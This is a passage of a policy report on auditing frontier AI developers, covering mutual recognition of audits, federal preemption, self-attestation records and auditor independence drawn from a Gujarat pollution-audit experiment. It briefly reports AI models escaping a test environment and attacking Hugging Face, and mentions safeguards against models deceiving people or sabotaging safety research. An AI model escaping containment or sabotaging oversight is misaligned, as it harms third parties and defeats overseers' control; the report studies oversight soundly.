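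The FRONTIER Act lets officials prescribe report formats but doesn't require them to. It requires developers' transparency reports to include summaries that software can read, but has no such requirement for auditors' reports. Officials should probably write the format before the first audits begin, since firms will be reluctant to change templates they have already built.

One drawback of a format is that auditors tend to report only what it requires. Nearly every New York audit covered only the groups that the law listed. A good format would leave room for auditors to describe unanticipated problems.

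### When one government accepts another's audit

A government can agree to accept an audit that another government required. When two governments accept each other's audits, the arrangement is called mutual recognition. Fennick would then hire one auditor and send the same report to several authorities.

Illinois already lets developers comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, as California and New York do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Illinois adds a condition: the federal standard must require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. The White House accord couldn't meet this condition because it has no binding requirements.

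A federal compliance audit under Section 4(c) might qualify under Illinois's rules. It gives the auditor better access than an Illinois audit does but covers less, because the Illinois auditor must also check the developer's transparency reports and public statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois could sensibly accept the federal finding on the framework and ask for a short supplement on the rest. That would avoid most of the duplicated work without lowering the state's standard.

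Recognition works less well when one regime is much weaker than the other. If Illinois accepted any foreign or voluntary audit, Fennick would choose the easiest one available, which is auditor shopping on a larger scale. A shared audit is also only useful if readers can see which parts apply to a given company. New York City's law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same hiring tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers' reports with identical results and often couldn't tell why.

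Drug regulators have done this more carefully. The United States and the European Union now largely accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but American officials first spent several years assessing each EU country's inspectorate and watching its inspectors work. AI regulators have no comparable record to examine yet, so full mutual recognition is probably several years away. In the meantime, they could share some narrower work. For example, an IVO could use the results of an evaluation done for the EU code if the model version was the same and the IVO reran a sample of the tests.

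### What federal preemption would change

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national audit rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9 of the July bill would preempt, or override, some state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing of that risk, or incident reporting.

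Preemption would help Fennick less than the sponsors' argument suggests. Without the FRONTIER Act, Fennick would have four outside reviews a year: the Illinois audit, two EU evaluations and the accord audit. The July bill would remove the Illinois audit but add three federal ones, raising the total to six. Preemption would help more if another ten states passed their own audit laws.

The word "new" in Section 9 could refer to obligations beyond those in the federal act, or to obligations that a state creates after the act passes. On the second reading, the Illinois audit would survive. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the first reading, because it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But a court would give more weight to the text of the act. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over the word by naming those laws in the act itself.

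The bill would also leave three gaps:

- **Timing:** Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply at once, while federal audits begin a year later. If the bill became law on July 1, 2028, Illinois would have to stop enforcing its audits that day, and developers would have until July 1, 2029 to hire a federal auditor.
- **Coverage:** A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would owe an audit in Illinois. It would fall below the federal spending threshold, and Section 9 would stop Illinois from requiring one.
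- **Subject:** Nobody would audit the transparency reports and public statements that Illinois includes.

Congress could close the first two gaps by overriding a state audit only for developers that already have a federal one. It could close the third by adding those subjects to the federal audit.

Some state rules would survive. The bill preserves laws about how employers and other users deploy AI, so it shouldn't affect Local Law 144. It also preserves laws about which AI systems state governments buy. Illinois could perhaps refuse to buy from any developer that hadn't passed a state audit, which would bring back part of the overlap for developers that want to sell to the state.

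The drafts differ on how long the override would last and how far it would reach. According to Roll Call, the June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, whereas the override in Section 9 of the July bill has no expiry date. If Congress passed Trahan's revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place, the Illinois provision for accepting federal audits would matter more, because it could remove the duplicate audit while preserving the state's power to require a good one.

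### When a second audit is worth paying for

Some duplication is useful because auditors miss things. Suppose two auditors each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious fault at Fennick. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent.

But auditors who share evidence tend to share mistakes. If both auditors rely on Fennick's evidence file, and half of each auditor's misses happen because the file doesn't show the fault, the probability that both miss it rises to about 18 percent. The second audit still helps, but much less than it appears to. If the file caused all the misses, the second audit would catch nothing the first had missed, and two clean reports would make readers more confident for no good reason.

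The New York Comptroller's review of companies that the city had already checked found 17 potential violations, at least 16 of which the city had missed. A second examination can therefore add a lot, but the review doesn't show that every audit needs repeating, since the city's first check seems to have been unusually poor.

When the Under Secretary orders an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, the FRONTIER Act doesn't require a different IVO to do it. A firm that checks its own work may repeat its mistake, so officials should choose another firm and have it gather some evidence itself. For example, the second firm could compare Fennick's list of models with Fennick's computing bills, or write its own disguised requests to test the biology filter. It wouldn't need to repeat every interview.

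Hartmann and colleagues would also let researchers, journalists and civil society groups do some of this checking. They argue that the AI Act should have given approved researchers access to AI systems, just as the Digital Services Act gives them access to platforms' data. Outsiders with no contract with the company would probably notice different problems than a hired auditor would. They would be less suited to examining Fennick's most dangerous material, which the company has good reason to show to very few people.

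More auditors also mean more false alarms. If each auditor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a serious failure, two independent auditors have almost a 10 percent chance of producing at least one such report. If the auditors disagree, Fennick would naturally quote the more favorable report. Someone has to decide what happens then, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't set out a procedure for a conflict between the compliance auditor and the IVO.

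A reasonable procedure would give the two auditors a few weeks to compare their evidence and then publish a joint explanation of any remaining disagreement. If they had used different definitions, officials could clarify the rule. If one had seen evidence that the other hadn't, the other could examine it and revise its report. If they still disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable, the Under Secretary would have to decide, and having both arguments would be better than having a single report that hid the difficulty of the decision.

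## How reliable self-attestation has been

Nobody knows what share of AI developers' safety statements are true, because outsiders have checked few of them. California's SB 53 has been in force for about a year, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. American defence contractors and software companies have vouched for their own security for longer, and some of the contractors have paid millions of dollars to settle claims that their statements were false.

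### The first year of SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. Verification needs the most work. They say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and conclude that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. These are fairly friendly critics, as contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives developers' reports.

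ARI warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first public accusation did come from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, in February. Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

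OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. At that level, the framework called for safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

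OpenAI's evidence was weak even under its own reading of the framework. The company has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. An auditor who had studied the framework before the release could at least have made OpenAI choose a reading while it still had time to add the safeguards.

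The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public since. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state cleared OpenAI, is still investigating or never opened a case. The Midas Project can't sue over the matter itself, because SB 53 allows private lawsuits only by whistleblowers over retaliation, according to the law firm Steptoe.

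A developer can also comply fully with SB 53 while the public record omits some of the developer's most serious problems. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but state officials said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and had moved risk assessments for internally used models from public documents to confidential summaries for the state. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to extend the law to models still in training.

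### Anthropic's account and METR's

The best comparison between a company's own report and an outside review concerns how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Faster research leaves less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives, so Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's project.

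In its second risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in a private version it gave METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two in that version and called the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

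Anthropic gave METR access from August 12 to October 29 but could refuse individual requests. METR's small team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and data on computing power and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so much of what it learned depended on Anthropic's data.

Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation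 and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the doubling but didn't say it applied only to well-specified tasks.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

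The public sentence may have been literally true, because 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure this kind of acceleration to within 2 percent, and Anthropic acknowledged doubt in its private report that it left out of the public one. METR's October finding doesn't prove the August sentence false, because it covers a later date and compares progress with an earlier period, not with what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. A ban on materially false statements would probably not cover a sentence like this, but an outside reader with the private figures still noticed the problem.

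Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) face a similar difficulty, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material, so readers at least know where they are taking METR's word.

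METR's other reviews of Anthropic gave mixed results. In March, METR reviewed a sabotage risk report for one model and found the evidence "generally clearly represented". In May, it found that the section on automated research in the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Staff impressions are weak evidence for this sort of claim. In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the company's overall progress at about twice the old rate.

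A fourth review, of the August report's section on misalignment, used much less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. A reviewer with only that report can judge whether the argument follows from the stated facts, but is unlikely to find factual errors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

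Anthropic has corrected itself at least once. In August 2026, it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. It then revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons, according to its blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The earlier rating appears to have been an honest mistake, which a penalty for lying wouldn't have prevented, though outside testing of the classifiers during those eleven months might have.

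In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic voluntarily revealed in August, provided it hadn't left out the worst. This is a reason not to generalise from Anthropic, since a less candid developer would probably avoid the reviews it volunteered for. Even so, outsiders found one section of its report poorly supported and another too reassuring.

### Defence contractors' security scores

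Since November 2020, the US defence department has required many contractors to grade their own cybersecurity. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met. There are 110 requirements, and the lowest possible score is −203. The contractor files its score in a government database. The department's rules assign "low" confidence to this score because the contractor produced it. Government assessors examine some contractors more closely, and in the most thorough checks they have the contractor's staff demonstrate that the controls work.

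In January 2021, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle the case.

The Georgia Institute of Technology reported a score of 98 in December 2020. The Justice Department alleged that this score described a campus-wide system that didn't exist, and that the laboratory doing the defence work had gone without antivirus software. The university's research corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025. Both cases came to light through whistleblowers, so they don't show how many other contractors filed wrong scores.

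Government audits suggest the problem went well beyond these two. In 2019, the department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined didn't consistently use required controls, including strong passwords and multifactor authentication. In a 2023 review of five earlier audits, the inspector general found that contracting officials had repeatedly failed to set up ways to verify compliance. Most of the weaknesses were basic, and an inspector could find them in a day or two.

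However, many contractors gave themselves low scores. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, only 13 percent reported a score of 70 or higher. CyberSheath, the security company that commissioned the survey, sells help with these requirements, so it benefits from low scores. Even so, many companies that might have signed a statement that their security was adequate seem to have admitted shortcomings when they had to complete a detailed checklist. The checklist also made it possible to prove MORSECORP's claim false, because someone else could go through the same list and get a different score.

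### The secure-software form

The government tried a looser form of self-attestation with software companies. After Russian hackers got into federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software, a 2021 executive order called for stricter standards. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use software only from producers that attested to secure development practices. The government's cybersecurity agency released the attestation form in March 2024, and agencies had to start collecting it for critical software that June and for other software that September.

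The chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign the form, which included a warning that a wilfully false statement could be a crime. A company could avoid signing by having an approved outside assessor check its practices. But several of the claims were hard to disprove. For example, the signer promised that the company had made a "good-faith effort" to maintain trusted sources of code, and that it kept records of where the code came from "to the greatest extent feasible". If an attacker slipped malicious code into a product, the company could still argue that it had made an effort and that better records weren't feasible.

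Agencies could ask for supporting documents, but nobody routinely checked whether the forms were true. In January 2025, President Joe Biden ordered officials to collect evidence for the attestations, verify a sample, publish the results and refer companies that failed verification to the Attorney General. President Donald Trump cancelled those instructions in June 2025, before the checks had begun. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the mandate, calling the process "unproven and burdensome", and let each agency decide whether to keep using the form.

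The word "unproven" was fair, since no public evidence shows that companies that signed the form wrote safer software. But the government had removed the checks that could have produced such evidence. Lawmakers writing AI rules should expect the same complaint about any statement that companies must prepare and officials don't read.

### Liability for a false statement

The False Claims Act is the main American law against making false statements to the government to get paid. It applies if a company knew that its claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower who brings the case usually gets 15 to 30 percent of the amount recovered.

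Suppose Fennick, the invented developer, sells a model to a federal agency and certifies that it tested the exact version delivered, but it skipped the test. If the agency lost $2 million as a result, Fennick could owe $6 million plus penalties. But Fennick would be liable only if the false statement was material, which broadly means it mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if officials keep paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence the violation wasn't material. So a form that officials file without reading is a weak safeguard and also a weak basis for a lawsuit.

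The Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud in October 2021 and announced about fifteen settlements by the end of 2025. Tens of thousands of companies handle sensitive defence information, so the chance of a penalty in any year has been tiny. The cases are slow. MORSECORP settled four years after it filed its score, and the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 in a case that a former employee started in 2015. A frontier model might be replaced several times before a case like that ended. No public case seems to have been based on the secure-software form.

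The False Claims Act wouldn't cover most statements under SB 53, because developers publish them for the public, not to obtain government money. The state laws have their own fines but don't offer whistleblowers a share. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California. The state also protects employees from retaliation, but legislators removed contractors from those protections before passing SB 53, according to the Assembly analysis. Contractors often test models, so they may know about a missing or altered test result.

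Securities law could be more demanding for developers that sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over a materially false registration statement, and good faith is generally no defense for the company. Anthropic said in its filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected. It isn't clear whether METR, the company's lawyers or new internal data prompted the change, but the prospect of investor lawsuits gave Anthropic a good reason not to understate its expected progress.

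### Conditions that make statements truer

Tax returns provide much better data on the reliability of self-reporting than any of these schemes. The Internal Revenue Service used random audits and other evidence to estimate how much income Americans misreported from 2014 to 2016. They misreported about 1 percent of wages, which employers report to the government and withhold tax from, but 55 percent of income that nobody else reports, such as much of what small businesses earn. Wage earners probably report more accurately mainly because they know the government already has the figure, not because they are much more honest.

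A Danish experiment supports the same conclusion. In a 2011 study of more than 40,000 taxpayers, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found very little evasion on income that a third party had reported and a great deal on income that taxpayers reported themselves. When the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit, self-reported income rose.

For AI, this suggests getting some records from sources other than the developer. Fennick's cloud provider could report how much computing power each training run used, and an outside laboratory could send its test results to the state and Fennick at the same time. A false statement by Fennick would then conflict with records it doesn't control.

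| | Defence security scores | Secure-software form | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claims | Yes, 110 listed requirements | Partly | Only if the developer writes them | Only if the developer writes them |
| Records open to inspection | Yes | On request | Developers must keep what they redact, but not the test logs behind it | Yes, for the auditor |
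| Checks without a prior complaint | For some contractors | None in practice | None required | A yearly audit |
| Penalties | Triple damages, and repayment can reach millions | Possible prosecution, but no known case | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation |

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models are stronger in two of these respects. The European Commission can demand a provider's documents and test its models, and it can impose much larger fines. But the Commission doesn't have to check providers on a fixed schedule, so they still can't tell how likely a check is.

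Requiring developers to make specific claims would be the cheapest improvement for the American states, because it would take no new inspectors. If California had required developers to state in their frameworks which conditions trigger each safeguard, OpenAI would have had to decide what its cybersecurity rule meant before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

Random checks would cost somewhat more, but there are few developers to check. If ten developers each released eleven models a year, officials could open two files from each developer and read twenty in total. A developer with one bad file would have only an 18 percent chance of getting caught, so California would also need to raise its maximum penalty a lot to deter a large company.

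## Whether auditors paid by the developer are independent

A developer usually chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. Suppose a developer called Fennick pays a firm $600,000 a year, and the firm finds that Fennick released a model before testing it. If the firm reports this as a material deviation, Fennick may hire another auditor next time. The firm could avoid that without lying, either by calling the late test a minor timing issue or by agreeing in advance to examine only Fennick's three largest models.

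An evaluator that charges nothing can face similar pressure because it needs access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so assessors may avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access to future models. Buck says Redwood Research could survive losing its official relationships with developers. A group that mainly tests unreleased models would have a much harder time surviving that loss.

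A legal mandate would stop Fennick from turning every auditor away, but Fennick could still pick a lenient one. If the resulting bias is large, a mandatory audit could be worse than self-attestation, because readers would trust the report more without having better reason to. The best evidence on the size of this bias comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements cost more than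 that, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed false reports.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around two large cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

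- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old rules paid about $480 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
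- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent over it. Even if the auditors were right about every plant they reported as over the limit, at least 56 percent of the plants with a clean reading were over it too. A regulator who ignored the audits and assumed that every plant had a 59 percent chance of breaking the limit would have been almost as well informed.

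Particulates were an unusually bad case. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit, so about a third of the passing readings they reported were false.

The new rules cut false clean readings by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of all readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from better incentives and not simply from better auditors.

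Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers think those readings were genuine.

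Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. After a recent back-check, auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised someone might check those plants too.

### What would work for a handful of AI developers

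A central pool would be fairly easy to set up. If ten developers each needed a $600,000 basic audit, a levy would have to raise $6 million a year, plus the cost of back-checks. A flat fee wouldn't suit companies of very different sizes, since auditing Fennick's eleven models takes more work than auditing two. Officials could instead set a daily rate high enough for auditors to do the work properly.

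Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Perhaps six teams could audit a frontier developer. If two of them already consulted for Fennick and a third had just hired one of Fennick's engineers, only three would be left to draw from. Fennick could also disqualify a strict team by offering it a small consulting contract.

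A regulator could more simply choose Fennick's auditor for a single three-year term that Fennick can't end or renew. The auditor would then have little to gain from pleasing Fennick, provided it couldn't sell Fennick other services afterwards. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't remove the incentive to please plants, because plants could switch auditors sooner and an auditor known to be lenient would attract other plants.

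Back-checks would work well for facts that a second person can verify. An official could compare the dates of a test and a release, or send the biology filter the same disguised requests the auditor used. With so few audits, officials could check part of every one. Suppose Fennick's report contains 40 findings of this kind and four are false. If officials recheck eight at random, they have a 61 percent chance of picking at least one of the false ones.

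It is much harder to back-check a judgement that Fennick's safeguards are adequate, because two careful auditors could disagree about it. An accuracy bonus would be a mistake for such judgements, since it would reward auditors for guessing the second examiner's opinion. Back-checks also don't reveal questions the auditor never asked. Gujarat's auditors had to measure a standard list of pollutants, whereas Fennick can negotiate a narrow audit unless the law sets a minimum scope.

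It is also unclear whether more truthful audits would make AI developers safer. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about 10 percent of the plants, so plant owners had good reason to worry about an honest report. A $1 million fine in Illinois would worry a large developer much less.

### Safeguards in AI laws and proposals

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act include several safeguards, but both let the developer choose its auditor.

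| Safeguard | Where it appears | How it compares with the Gujarat evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No financial interest in the developer | Illinois law | Prevents an auditor from owning shares, but the problem in Gujarat was the fee |
| No payment tied to findings | Illinois law | Rules out a reward for good news, though the auditor still wants next year's contract |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Illinois law; Brundage and colleagues | Weak alone, since everyone in Gujarat already knew the reports were unreliable |
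| Cooling-off periods | EU platform audits; Brundage and colleagues | Not part of the experiment |
| A licence that officials can revoke | FRONTIER Act, for IVOs | Gujarat could decertify auditors, and false reports were still common |
| Extra checks of finished work | FRONTIER Act, if officials order them | Close to back-checks, but the bill sets no minimum number |
| Pooled funding | Brundage and colleagues, as one option | Part of the successful package, but weak if the developer still chooses the auditor |
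| Assignment by a regulator | Neither law nor bill | Part of the successful package |

Disclosure is more useful when readers can act on it. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before the work begins, which would at least give a regulator time to object. She also wants independent reviews of assessors' work, which would be more useful if the reviewers repeated some of the tests.

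Cooling-off periods are meant to keep the prospect of future work from influencing an auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act bars a platform's auditor from selling it related services for a year before and a year after the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want people to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the reverse. This seems sensible, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it. But most people with the right expertise have worked at a developer or might want to, so a long waiting period would make the shortage of auditors worse.

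Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers as another source of funding for audits, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any payment model yet, because they think there is too little evidence about the alternatives.

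### Audits by public bodies

A government auditor doesn't depend on developers for business. American and British government institutes already test frontier models, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with work that "materially improved the security of our systems". But this testing depends on voluntary agreements. If a developer can withdraw after a harsh report, a public institute risks losing access just as a private auditor does. A law could fix that by giving officials a right to enter and test.

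Public bodies have other weaknesses. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed might pressure its inspectors, and Brundage and colleagues note that governments rarely publish much about their assessments. Gujarat isn't an encouraging precedent for relying on officials alone. Its High Court created the private audits because people thought the regulator's own inspections had failed.

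Governments may be better suited to back-checks than to whole audits. At the earlier estimate of 12 person-months for a basic audit, ten audits a year would take 120 person-months. Repeating a fifth of that work would take 24 person-months, or two full-time inspectors. Even a small state office could probably manage that if it could borrow technical experts from one of the institutes.

### Who pays the evaluators now

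Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for private evaluators. METR's stated practice, at least until 2025, was to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still depended on those companies for access to their models, which it accepted for free along with computing credits.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the Gujarat problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for evaluators who will work inside Anthropic and test its newest models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the arrangement is partly a second-party check, in which a customer inspects its supplier.

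Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal, saying that the money should come from a pool or the government but that neither source exists yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its requirements for evaluators and said they shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's paid evaluators don't seem to meet the financial part of that test. Anthropic could reduce their financial dependence now by putting several years of fees into a trust it doesn't control.

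Critics also doubt the independence of evaluators that developers don't pay. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, one METR board member used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test, under which a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He suggests imagining the same ties around an evaluator of oil companies.

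The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, but it isn't evidence that the findings are biased. Many of these donors give money because they fear AI, so they might push evaluators towards alarm as easily as towards leniency. In Gujarat, the pressure was in one direction, and back-checks measured its effect. Nobody has done similar checks on AI evaluators. Research on auditing has the same ties, since several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain if governments required more audits.

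Personal relationships may matter as much as money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably force METR to step aside, and thinks it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The lack of secure authority is the most serious problem, because a regulator could avoid a friendship by sending different people but can't protect an evaluator whose access depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

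### What their contracts let them publish

The public rarely sees the terms that evaluators work under. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers almost always negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, covering scope, access and the right to publish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Choosing the timing and depth makes sense for a company that wants help with its own tests, but it also lets the company limit what an outsider can find.

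METR's current agreement with Anthropic is better than most. Six METR employees have been working in Anthropic's offices since October, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

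The right to redact can matter nearly as much as a veto. Because Anthropic had redacted so much of the assessment of its research speed-up, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor draws a public conclusion from private facts, though he doesn't mean this as an insult. Some of it is unavoidable when publishing the facts would help a competitor or an attacker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for instance, relied on a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence. Readers still have to trust METR about what it saw. They would have to take less on trust if a government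 official could read the full report and overrule unnecessary redactions.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the law and policy site Just Security on October 22, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly. The best available defence is one Anthropic made in an update a week earlier. It said that it can't publish everything, so it lets evaluators see far more than the public can and share their reasoned conclusions.

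That is a good argument for giving evaluators access, but it doesn't show that they are independent. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, decides what METR must redact, and could presumably end either arrangement. No outside body checks a sample of their work. METR's refusal of fees is an improvement on the old rules in the Gujarat experiment, but the rest of the arrangement looks fairly similar to them.

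### Whether reputation and liability are enough

A defender of the current system could reply that auditors have too much to lose by favoring the developers who pay them. Clients hire an auditor for its credibility, so after a single exposed failure it could lose most of its clients and be sued by people who relied on its report.

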